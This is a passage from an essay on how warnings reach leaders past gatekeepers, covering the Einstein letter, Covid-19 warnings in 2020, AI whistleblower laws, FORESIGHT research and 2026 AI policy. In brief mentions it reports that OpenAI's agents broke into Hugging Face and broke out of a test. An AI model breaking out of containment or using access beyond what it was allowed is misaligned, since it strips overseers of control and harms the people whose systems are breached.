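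In the letter, dated 2 August, Einstein wrote that a chain reaction in uranium could almost certainly be achieved soon, and that very powerful bombs were "conceivable", though much less certain. He asked Roosevelt to appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists.

Sachs then became a gatekeeper himself. Szilard gave him the letter in mid-August, and Sachs held it for about eight weeks. Germany invaded Poland in the meantime, and Szilard began to wonder whether to find another courier. When Sachs met Roosevelt on 11 October, he read aloud his own summary, which put energy and medicine ahead of bombs. Roosevelt still recognized the military importance and, by Sachs's account, told his aide, General Edwin Watson, "This requires action."

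Roosevelt responded by forming a committee under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards. At its first meeting, an army officer told the physicists that it usually took two wars to learn whether a new weapon was any good. The committee agreed to provide $6,000 for materials, and the money arrived the following February. It also sent Roosevelt a report, and Watson replied that the president would keep it on file. Sachs had gotten the warning to Roosevelt, who then gave it to a committee with little money and no sense of urgency.

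Britain moved faster. In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of a rare form of uranium. Their figure was much too low, but they were right that an aircraft could carry such a bomb. A government committee code-named MAUD spent 15 months checking the idea and reported in July 1941 that about 11 kilograms would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that Britain could have a bomb by the end of 1943. British officials had been sending the committee's papers to Briggs.

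Mark Oliphant, who ran the Birmingham physics department, flew to the United States that August on radar business and asked why nobody had responded. He wrote later that Briggs had put the papers in a safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant told the committee bluntly that it should be working on a bomb. He then went to Ernest Lawrence, an influential physicist in California, who pressed the case with James Conant, deputy to Vannevar Bush. Bush directed wartime research, reported directly to Roosevelt, and had overseen Briggs's committee since June 1940. On 9 October 1941, almost exactly two years after Sachs's visit, Bush took the British findings to the president, who told him to press ahead.

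Popular accounts may give Oliphant too much credit. Bush had received a draft of the MAUD report in July from an American physicist who had attended the committee, so Briggs's safe did not hold the only copy. Oliphant probably mattered most by getting senior American physicists to insist on action when Bush needed their support. Bush could also give Roosevelt a quantity of uranium, a cost and a date, whereas Einstein had been able to offer only a possibility.

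Szilard's warning about Germany was, strictly speaking, a false alarm. The German army concluded in 1942 that it could not build a bomb in time to affect the war. Nobody in New York could have known that in 1939, and $6,000 was a small price for finding out more. But the letter helped start the programme that produced the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Einstein later called signing it a great mistake, though he thought the fear of a German bomb partly excused it.

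### Other departments and legislators

Oliphant got results by going over Briggs's head to the people who oversaw the committee. When nobody higher up will listen either, the sender can try another department. This works best when that department has its own reason to care and its own route to the leader. It is riskier than speaking privately to a friend of the president, because the first department will notice and may treat the sender as an enemy.

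Legislators can make people answer questions they would ignore if an engineer asked. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions and a deadline of 1 October. The risk to someone who takes a warning to a legislator depends on the country. American federal employees have had a legal right to petition Congress since 1912, whereas British civil servants who give evidence to parliamentary committees do so on behalf of their ministers. In either country, if one party adopts a warning, the other may resist it.

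### Legally protected disclosure

Some laws protect people who take a warning to an outside authority, but these laws have been a poor fit for AI workers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put nearly $2 million of equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of lawbreaking, and that many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

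California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, partly answers that complaint. It protects employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people in the company about a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", even if the company has broken no law. The threshold is high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The act covers only staff whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so a programmer on another team who finds the same evidence must rely on older laws. Winshell (2025) argued in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted.

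Large developers in California must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. The updates are useful even to someone who never contacts the attorney general, because an update that lists no action is good evidence of a blockage.

The European Union's whistleblower directive has explicitly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. An employer must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Someone may go public and keep legal protection if they have also reported to the authorities and seen no appropriate action in the time allowed, or if they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent danger. The directive covers only breaches of law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignores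 a severe danger may be breaking the Act.

The directive also makes the employer prove that a dismissal had nothing to do with the report, which could decide many cases. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues deciding whether to speak up can tell who is right.

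Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect private-sector workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger is not catastrophic. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. By June 2026 it had not moved beyond referral to a committee, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass.

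Until Congress enacts such protections, an American AI worker's protection depends largely on the state and on whether the danger breaks a law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, also found gaps in Grassley's bill. It could leave out evaluators whom companies hire to test their models, and employees who report violations of state AI laws. The defence amendment covers contractors. Whistleblower groups also fear that Congress will grant these protections in exchange for cancelling state AI laws, a bargain that Transparency International U.S. (2025) urged it never to make.

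### Emails, memos and a press call, early 2020

Several American officials tried to go around their usual channels as Covid-19 spread. In January 2020 Duane Caneva, chief medical officer at the Department of Homeland Security, gathered experts from inside and outside government in an email group called "Red Dawn". *The New York Times* published many of the emails that April.

Carter Mecher, a doctor at the Department of Veterans Affairs, wrote on 28 January, "Any way you cut it, this is going to be bad." In February he used the outbreak on the cruise ship Diamond Princess to estimate how severe the disease would be, and argued for closing schools early. On 23 February Eva Lee, a modeller at Georgia Tech, told the group about a young woman from Wuhan who had apparently infected relatives while showing no symptoms. Robert Kadlec, the health department's head of emergency preparedness, asked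 if this was true, since it would mean the government's screening had a large hole.

The emails let experts in different departments check each other's figures within hours. But most members could not approach the president, so they needed Kadlec, who was senior enough to act on their warnings. By 24 February, he and other officials had agreed to recommend social distancing to President Donald Trump on his return from India.

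Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, already worked in the White House and wrote memos outside his own subject. On 29 January he warned the National Security Council that a pandemic could kill about half a million Americans and cost up to $5.7 trillion. He argued that the government should stop travel from China at once if the chance of a pandemic was above roughly 1 per cent. A 1 per cent chance of losing $5.7 trillion is an expected loss of $57 billion, and he estimated that a ban would cost about $3 billion a month. This comparison justifies a ban only if it would have prevented the pandemic, and by then it could probably only have delayed it.

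In his second memo, on 23 February, Navarro warned of up to 100 million infections and one to two million deaths, and asked for $3 billion for treatments, vaccines and protective equipment. More than a million Americans eventually died. Trump said in April that he had not seen the memos, though he had restricted travel from China two days after the first memo.

Colleagues had reason to discount Navarro, a long-standing critic of China whose first memo recommended a measure against China. As with the biased adviser in the cheap-talk model, his audience could not tell a real alarm from his usual ones. He also used the same access and persistence to push bad advice. In April he pressed the White House task force to promote hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, as a treatment for Covid-19. Large trials found no benefit, and in June the drug regulator withdrew its emergency authorisation.

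Nancy Messonnier, who ran the respiratory disease centre at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gave her warning in public, on a press call on 25 February. She said that community spread was a question of when, not if, and that disruption to everyday life "might be severe". She also said she had asked her children's school district about its plans for teaching online. Share prices, already falling, dropped about 3 per cent that day.

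*The New York Times* reported that Trump, flying home from India, telephoned Alex Azar, the health secretary, to complain that Messonnier had frightened people. The meeting at which Kadlec and his colleagues meant to recommend social distancing did not take place. Instead, on 26 February, Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the response. The same day, health officials announced a California case with no known link to travel, early evidence that Messonnier was right.

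Trump recommended social distancing on 16 March, almost three weeks after the cancelled meeting. Messonnier kept her post and stayed at the agency until May 2021, but she soon disappeared from public view. After early March, the agency went more than two months without a regular press briefing.

The delay can't be blamed simply on her. Trump had been playing down the virus before she spoke, and he might have rejected the plan on 26 February anyway. Her press calls were part of her job, and they gave the schools, hospitals and families that listened more time to prepare. But officials elsewhere in the government had a way to reach the president that week, and she may have helped to block it without knowing it existed. Before going public, an official should ask colleagues whether anyone else is about to reach the leader.

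### Open letters and resignations

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test, employees of several leading AI companies went public with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. More than 1,100 people signed at first, and Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 signatures by 2 August.

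The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Most employees therefore risked far less by signing than Kokotajlo had risked two years earlier. The obstacle was competition, not a hostile employer, because each company and country feared that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

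A public list of names helps with that problem in a way that private warnings cannot. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Google and OpenAI staff reasoned similarly in a letter on military AI earlier in 2026. They said officials were playing the companies off against each other, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*).

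As a warning to a leader, the July letter was less complete. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown then. They gave no probability or date and did not name a responsible official, so an aide could agree with all of it and still not know whose job it was to reply.

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, took his warning public on 8 September when he announced his resignation on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" and that some people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight.

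Two days later Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, wrote that the posts had "jolted" some lawmakers, and that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune might introduce a safety bill within a week. LaCasse went further, saying the resignation had largely motivated the bill, but the dates do not support this. Klobuchar had said on 30 July that she and Thune would advance a bill straight after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). Any urgency Coxon added did not last. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, and Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the November election.

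By 4 December, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Lawmakers had also seen several break-ins by AI agents and an election by then, so no one can say how much one resignation contributed to the proposals.

### Rescue and noise

The best argument for going around gatekeepers is that they will sometimes be wrong about a danger so large that the leader needs to know about it, as when Briggs left the MAUD papers in a safe during the Second World War. The best objection is that the leader would receive many more false warnings and might still not receive the real one. In the earlier example, the strict private secretary dropped 990 warnings, one of which was real. If one in twenty of the rejected senders finds another route, about fifty more warnings reach the leader, with only a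 5 per cent chance that the real one is among them. If the sender of the real warning is ten times as persistent as the others, the chance is 50 per cent.

Whether bypassing helps therefore depends on whether people who are right try harder than people who are wrong. Strong evidence probably makes people more persistent, as it did Oliphant, but so do ambition, a fixed idea and a large following. A leader who hears mostly from those who get past the staff will hear a lot from people like Navarro and from anyone who can attract 100 million readers. Someone still has to check the claims, and a leader's friends can seldom do that.

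A high financial risk screens out some weak warnings, since an employee who risks $2 million almost certainly means what they say. But sincere people can still be mistaken, and the risk also silences people who are right but can't afford to lose their income. Whistleblower protection lowers the risk, so it will bring in more weak warnings along with more true ones. That is worthwhile if the warnings go to a body with the time and skill to examine evidence, such as an attorney general's office or a specialist regulator, but not if they go straight to a prime minister.

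Losing access matters most to people who will need it again. A virologist may have to warn governments about several outbreaks in a career, and each warning will be easier to deliver if the private office still returns calls. The virologist can protect some goodwill by telling the gatekeeper before going around them, sending the same text by both routes, and asking only for a meeting or a test that would settle the question. A gatekeeper who knows a second copy is coming also has a reason to look again at the first.

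How many of the less drastic routes to try first should depend on how quickly the danger could cause harm. An engineer worried about a dam with a 1 per cent yearly risk of failure can wait the three months that European law allows an employer to respond, since the chance of failure in that time is about one in 400. An epidemic that doubles every three and a half days would double about 26 times in three months, so a virologist who has had no answer by Friday may have to start calling other departments that afternoon.

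## What makes a leader act on a warning

A warning that gets past every gatekeeper can still have no effect. The leader has to notice it, believe it, give it priority over other business and then act. King's College London's *More About Foresight* explains that FORESIGHT, Christoph Meyer's research project on warnings about war, studied these as separate steps. For example, a minister may initial the weekend papers without reading a dam engineer's warning, or read it but trust the energy department's assurances instead. A minister who believes the warning may still deal with a rail strike first, and one who decides to lower the reservoir may find that nobody has the legal power to make the dam's owner do it.

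Experts put most of their effort into getting warnings noticed and believed, but warnings may be more likely to fail at the later steps. Suppose a minister has a 90 per cent chance of noticing a warning, an 80 per cent chance of then believing it, a 20 per cent chance of giving it priority and a 70 per cent chance of carrying out the decision. The warning leads to action about 10 per cent of the time. Writing it so well that the minister was certain to notice and believe it would raise this to 14 per cent. Doubling the chance that the minister gives it priority would raise it to 20 per cent.

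### Unwilling leaders or weak warnings

Alexander George, who had proposed multiple advocacy, later wrote about warnings with Jane Holl, who ran a Carnegie commission on preventing war. In *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997), they considered early warning essential to prevention but thought leaders often had it and failed to respond. Accepting a warning may force leaders to make a decision they have been avoiding, which gives them a motive to doubt it.

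George had already seen in the case of Korea that leaders find it harder to accept a warning that calls their policy into question. In early 1950 the Truman administration had reports that North Korea might attack the South, but it had left South Korea outside the line that American forces would defend. Taking the reports seriously would have meant reopening that policy. When the attack came in June, Truman reversed the policy within days. On this view, the main obstacle is a leader's lack of receptivity, or readiness to hear unwelcome news, and a better forecast would have made little difference.

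Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) challenged this account in *Warning about War*. They thought that earlier writers had looked back from a disaster and counted every report that mentioned trouble as a warning. In their scheme, a full warning can make three claims: what will happen, why it matters to the recipient and what the recipient can do. "The spillway is cracked" covers only part of the first. An engineer who adds that 9,000 voters live below the dam, and that lowering the reservoir by four metres before winter would protect them, covers all three. Meyer and colleagues also measured success by degrees, so a warning that changed a minister's mind counted as a partial success even if war followed.

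The book chapter *Inside-Up Warnings within States and International Organisations* describes a comparison of how the United States, Britain, Germany, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe handled warnings, including in-depth studies of four conflicts. It calls this a best-case design because all six had committed themselves to preventing conflict.

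### Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine

On 11 January 1994 General Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, cabled UN headquarters in New York about a militia informant who said he had orders to register all the Tutsi in Kigali and suspected that the purpose was to kill them. Dallaire planned to seize the militia's weapons within 36 hours. Headquarters forbade the raid and told him to take the information to Rwanda's president. The genocide began in April and killed at least half a million people.

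*Preventing the Bloodbath* blames a lack of political will, arguing that Dallaire's superiors held him back because they sensed that the major powers, especially the United States, had little commitment to Rwanda. *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019), the Rwanda chapter in *Warning about War*, reports that most of the sources such accounts cite contained no actual warning and gave a more ambiguous picture.

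Dallaire's cable lends some support to both. Unlike most of the other reports, it described a plot and proposed an action, and headquarters still refused. But Dallaire wrote that he had reservations about the informant's change of heart and could not rule out a trap. That possibility would have worried his superiors greatly, because they had watched the UN mission in Somalia fall apart after American soldiers died there three months earlier.

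In Darfur, in western Sudan, government troops and an allied militia began a campaign of killing and expulsion in mid-2003. Andrew Natsios, who ran the US Agency for International Development, and Mukesh Kapila, the senior UN official in Sudan, did most to raise the alarm. In March 2004, after UN headquarters had failed to respond to his reports, Kapila went on BBC radio and compared Darfur to Rwanda. He left his post within weeks. *What Makes Individual Officials Persuasive Warners?* (2019) concludes that the two men needed credibility to be noticed and believed, but that it was not always enough, and that they also had to try repeatedly, use other channels and be willing to risk their careers.

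The book treats Darfur as a successful warning because governments came to accept it. Yet the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Unwilling and Unable* (2020) cites UN sources that put the deaths at 300,000 or more, with over two million people displaced. Most of the failure lay in what governments did after they accepted the warning.

In August 2008, Russia and Georgia fought a five-day war over South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia. A few months earlier, officials had warned EU governments about Abkhazia, Georgia's other breakaway region, with some success. *Explaining Differences in Persuasiveness* (2019) found that the impact of the warnings varied by region and by government. Governments differed in how much they feared Russia and what policy they already favoured, and some suspected that the people warning them were pursuing their own country's interests.

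The same kind of suspicion weakened the warnings that a few senior ministers gave their EU colleagues before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. *Warning within EU Institutions and the Ukrainian-Russian Conflict of 2013–2014* (2019) adds that the warnings were few and late, that other crises occupied ministers, and that reliable intelligence was scarce. The EU's new diplomatic service was partly unable and partly unwilling to persuade the European Commission.

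### Who persuades, and when

Across their cases, FORESIGHT's researchers found that a warning's source mattered more than its content, because leaders noticed only certain sources. The most effective sources were senior officials who had recently been in the country concerned and whom the leader saw as part of their own circle, with similar politics and some personal connection. Articles in quality newspapers came next, when written by journalists with a record of informed writing about that country.

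A technical expert can rarely meet those conditions but can look for someone who does. For example, if the energy minister's former adviser now chairs the water regulator, an engineer worried about a dam's spillway should take that person to see it.

Once a source had the leader's attention, the content of the warning also helped. *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer, 2020) describes one of the most successful warnings the team found. Besides covering the humanitarian suffering, it told the recipients how evangelical Christians at home would react and how that reaction might hurt the recipients at the next election. Comparisons with familiar cases also worked. Governments acted early against ethnic conflict in Macedonia in 2001 partly because they remembered Kosovo. But such comparisons can mislead, as memories of the 2009 swine flu did in Britain in early 2020.

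*When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, the conclusion of a book by Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), also gives weight to factors outside a warner's control. These include how hard the danger is to diagnose, how much the leader has at stake in the country, what else is on the agenda and which policy the government already prefers.

### Testing one view against the other

EU governments heard warnings about the Georgia dispute at about the same time but reacted differently. This suggests that the quality of a warning does not decide its effect, which favours George and Holl's explanation. But a general unwillingness to listen cannot explain why warnings about Abkhazia had more success than warnings about South Ossetia a few months later.

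The book covers only governments and organisations that had promised to prevent conflict, which leaves out those least willing to listen. Its finding that warnings often failed even there is good evidence that willingness is not enough, but little evidence of how much unwillingness matters elsewhere. All four conflicts also turned violent, so the book cannot show how leaders treat equally persuasive warnings that turn out to be wrong. The wider project did include Estonia in the early 1990s, where the feared conflict never came, according to the European Research Council's *How research helps to prevent armed conflicts* (2012).

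Inquiries could do better by first establishing what leaders had heard. In *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer suggest asking who was surprised, in what way and when, before judging anyone's performance. A government could go further and log every serious warning on the day it arrives, including those that later prove false, and record how far each one got through the four steps.

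Meyer has since moved towards the older view. In *Why intelligence-based foresight has lacked impact* (2026), he wrote that analysis and leaders' attitudes both matter, but that "receptivity and willingness to use are more important". He was discussing long-range foresight, which exposes weaknesses that leaders feel they lack the money or political capital to fix. A warning about a rare, severe danger is more like long-range foresight than like a warning of imminent war.

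The two views probably apply to different steps. Persuasion seems to determine whether leaders notice and believe a warning, while willingness has more to do with whether they prioritize it and act on it. Darfur fits this division, as does Ukraine in 2022, when governments imposed the heaviest sanctions only after the invasion, according to The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*.

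### How likely is likely enough

Leaders should act on a warning of severe danger at much lower odds than the better-than-even chance they often look for. Suppose a precaution costs £1 billion and would halve a loss of £100 billion. It saves £50 billion if the harm comes and nothing if it doesn't, so its average saving exceeds its cost once the probability of harm is above 2 per cent. More generally, a precaution is worth taking when the probability of harm is higher than the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent.

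If a danger has a 5 per cent chance of occurring, a £1 billion precaution that would prevent £50 billion of harm returns an average of £2.50 for each pound spent, even though the harm would not occur 19 times in 20. If an aide writes "remote chance" instead of the figure, the leader can't tell whether the danger is likely enough to justify the spending.

The probability must cover the same period as the precaution. A measure that costs £1 billion and protects the town for one year is not worth buying against a 1 per cent yearly chance. A new spillway that costs the same but lasts ten years has an almost 10 per cent chance of being needed, and saves nearly £5 billion on average. Because the rule uses average cost, it gives too little weight to a loss from which a country could not recover. It also ignores any harm the precaution itself may do, as the 1976 swine flu vaccine did.

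Leaders often weigh the precaution differently, because the £1 billion comes out of this year's budget and nobody gets credit for a disaster that didn't happen. FORESIGHT found little political reward for prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, likewise found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. If a leader expects credit for only a tenth of the loss prevented, the £1 billion precaution becomes attractive when the chance of disaster reaches 20 per cent, instead of 2 per cent.

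### Eleven false alarms in twelve

Suppose the harm has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year. A warning system gives an alarm before 90 per cent of real cases, but also in 10 per cent of quiet years. Over a thousand years, it would give an average of 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

| | Harm comes | Quiet year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| No alarm | 1 | 891 | 892 |
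| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 alarms are real, so the chance that any one alarm is real is about 8 per cent, or 1 in 12. Many people would guess 90 per cent, because they confuse the share of real cases that the system catches with the share of alarms that are real. Most alarms are false because quiet years far outnumber years with a real case.

The alarm is still very valuable because it raises the probability of harm from 1 per cent, where a one-year precaution is not worth its £1 billion cost, to 8 per cent, where the precaution saves about £4.2 billion on average. Responding to all 108 alarms would cost £108 billion and save £450 billion, although 99 of the responses would look like a waste. A year without an alarm has about a 0.1 per cent chance of harm, so the leader can safely skip the precaution.

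Alarms come about once in nine years and real ones about once in 111. An expert with a 35-year career will raise about four, with a 70 per cent chance that all of them are false. Four alarms are too few to show the long-run average. If all four are false, a minister who judges the expert by results will wrongly conclude that the expert cannot be trusted.

### Crying wolf

*Warning Against Recurring Risks*, a mathematical study prompted by the World Health Organization's difficulty in alerting governments to pandemics, describes how an agency wants governments to respond strongly to today's danger but also needs to keep its reputation so that they respond to the next one. An agency worried about its reputation may therefore hold back a warning that its evidence justifies.

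Research on the public suggests that false alarms do some damage, though less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf implies. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). Tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths.

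In 1996, officials told people on the South Carolina coast to leave before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found in *Crying Wolf* (1998) that this false alarm had little influence on who left when Hurricane Fran approached two months later. People can watch a hurricane turn away and understand why the forecast was wrong, but they may not see why a tornado warning was false.

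Including a probability in a warning may help persuade people to act on it. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), volunteers decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice that was sometimes wrong. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly affect whether they followed the advice. Adding the probability of frost made them more likely to follow it and improved their decisions.

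Giving the same warning for large and small dangers may also wear people out. Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2019) note in *Efficient Warnings* that in 1977 Congress required warnings on products containing the sweetener saccharin, which posed minimal danger compared with the products that already carried warnings.

Leaders, unlike homeowners, have staff to keep records, so an expert can ask for a fairer test. The expert should say beforehand, "We expect about eleven in twelve of these alarms to be false, and we recommend acting on each." An office that covers 20 independent hazards of this kind would raise about 22 alarms in ten years, about two of them real, which is enough for a leader to start checking the expert's estimate.

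### A request the leader can grant

Meyer advises experts to include actions that a leader can take today, ideally with several options. Imperial College's epidemic model was influential in March 2020 partly because it showed how deaths might change under each policy then being discussed. But Meyer sees a dilemma, because an expert who suggests something politically unthinkable, as a lockdown first seemed in Britain, may lose credibility. Listing the cost of each option helps, because a leader can see what each would achieve for its cost and reject the extreme one without rejecting the warning.

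HCSS (2022), a Dutch research centre, recommends one-page alerts about coming conflicts, along with spoken warnings to senior policymakers at and between regular meetings. The National Intelligence University (2024) treats explicit warning, in which analysts alert people who have the authority to act, as separate from watching for danger. The evidence for this advice comes mainly from interviews and case studies. The advice is plausible, but nobody has randomly assigned leaders to receive warnings with or without a request.

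A cheap second test can make false alarms much less expensive. Suppose that after each alarm the government spends £50 million on another test, as accurate as the first and independent of it, and buys the £1 billion precaution only if that test is also positive. Of the 108 alarms in a thousand years, about 18 pass the second test, and eight of those are real. The government spends £23 billion instead of £108 billion and prevents £405 billion of losses instead of £450 billion, which leaves it about £40 billion better off.

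However, the government would do better to act on the first alarm if waiting for the second test reduced what the precaution could save by more than about a tenth. Waiting for a second dam inspection in a dry August is therefore sensible, but waiting for a second study of an epidemic that doubles twice a week may not be.

### Triggers agreed in advance

FORESIGHT found that organisations invest heavily in gathering information but often cannot decide quickly whether a warning is urgent or what to do about it. In its advice to the EU, published by the Egmont Institute (2013), the team recommended more support for local systems that combine warning and response. Triggers go further. People agree in advance that a measurable event will set off a decision or an action, which settles the argument before the danger arrives.

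Some of the best evidence comes from Bangladesh, where a flood forecast crossed an agreed level in July 2020 and a UN emergency fund released $5.2 million within hours. Aid agencies sent about $53 each to more than 20,000 households. Ashley Pople and colleagues, in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021), found that recipients were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than comparable households that received nothing. The forecast was good, floods come often enough to test the rules, and the money was already in the fund, but these three conditions seldom all hold for rare dangers.

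Triggers fail when the measurement arrives too late. Forecasters warned of a food crisis in Somalia from August 2010, but the large increase in aid followed the UN's declaration of famine in July 2011. That declaration requires, among other things, evidence that at least two people in every 10,000 are dying each day. About 258,000 people died in the crisis, roughly half before the declaration. Planners can allow for a delay if they know its length. If hospital admissions trail infections by a fortnight, and infections grow sixteenfold in that time, the threshold has to be a sixteenth of the level at which the leader wants to act.

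Preset thresholds also fail when leaders renegotiate them. In 2020 New York City's mayor, Bill de Blasio, promised to close schools if 3 per cent of the city's coronavirus tests over a week were positive. The rate reached 3 per cent on 18 November and schools closed the next day. But a far smaller share of tests in the schools was positive, and parents complained that restaurants stayed open. On 29 November de Blasio abandoned the threshold and announced that younger children would return. He may have been right, since the citywide rate was a poor measure of infection in schools, but the decision also showed everyone that the threshold could be changed.

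An agreement cannot stop a head of government who is determined to break it, but it can make breaking it harder by naming who takes the measurement, setting money aside and requiring a leader who overrides the trigger to publish the reasons. It should also set a date in a quiet period for revising the threshold, so that the first revision does not happen in an emergency.

### Rehearsals with the leader in the room

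A rehearsal tests whether people can carry out a decision, which a written warning cannot do. It also makes a remote danger easier to imagine. In March 1982 Ronald Reagan watched part of the Ivy League exercise, in which a former secretary of state played the president in a simulated nuclear attack. Thomas Reed, an aide who was there, recalled Reagan's shock as red dots covered a map of the United States. Reagan already hated nuclear weapons, so nobody can say how much the exercise influenced his later pursuit of arms cuts.

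When leaders skip an exercise, its lessons can be lost as the staff who attended leave government. A week before Donald Trump took office in January 2017, Barack Obama's outgoing officials took members of the new team through a simulated pandemic. Trump did not attend, and about two-thirds of his officials who did had left the government by the time Covid-19 arrived. Ministers took part in Britain's Exercise Cygnus, but officials still did not finish acting on most of its lessons.

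Rehearsals need repeating after each change of leader, with a named official responsible for fixing each fault they expose. A new energy minister could spend an hour in September rehearsing a flood with the dam's owner and the engineer, and ask who would order the gates open. If nobody has that power, the minister would have until the winter rains to create it.

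## How AI warnings moved through the White House in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic told US officials about the hacking abilities of its new AI model, Claude Mythos. About two months later President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI and cyber security. A comparable response to the uranium warning Einstein signed in 1939 took two years.

Signed orders and on-the-record statements establish the main events. Accounts of who persuaded whom are much less certain, because most come from anonymous sources who may have wanted to claim credit or blame a rival.

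### April: a hacking model and the banks

Anthropic was badly placed to deliver the warning itself. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly expressed disdain for the company, and its contacts with the White House had lapsed. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was the obvious official to take up a warning about hacking, since Congress had created his office in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy across government. Cairncross had come from Republican politics. At his confirmation hearing, he acknowledged that he lacked a "technical background in cyber" (Frazier, 2026, *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*).

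Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, took up the warning instead. His department had done little on AI before, but it is responsible for the banking system's security. Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, describes his response in its June guide, *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* Shortly before Mythos's release, he and Vice President JD Vance questioned the heads of major AI and technology companies about their models' security. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Bessent called together the chief executives of the largest banks. He called the model's capabilities a "step function change", meaning a sudden jump.

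Bessent also needed an ally close to the president. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, did not usually deal with AI day to day. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, which relies mostly on unnamed sources, reported that she was receptive to Bessent's worry about what Mythos could do to the financial sector and helped reopen communication with Anthropic.

Bessent passed on the part of the warning that concerned his own department. If criminals use an AI model to break into a bank, the Treasury has to deal with the consequences, but no department is similarly responsible for an AI system that its developers cannot control.

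Some cyber security experts argued instead that the panic over Mythos and a similar OpenAI model was premature and unjustified. Cairncross's position is less clear. Politico, as quoted by Frazier, reported that Bessent feared Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect banks and critical infrastructure. Axios reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. But Horizon relays reports that Cairncross's office led much of the drafting of the executive order. These accounts are compatible if Bessent pushed for urgent action while Cairncross's office drafted the order.

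### May: an order withdrawn

By May, officials had drafted an order on cyber resilience and on evaluating the most capable AI models before release. The order would also have directed agencies to send expertise and resources to organisations especially exposed to attacks using advanced AI. Trump planned a signing ceremony but withdrew the order a few hours beforehand.

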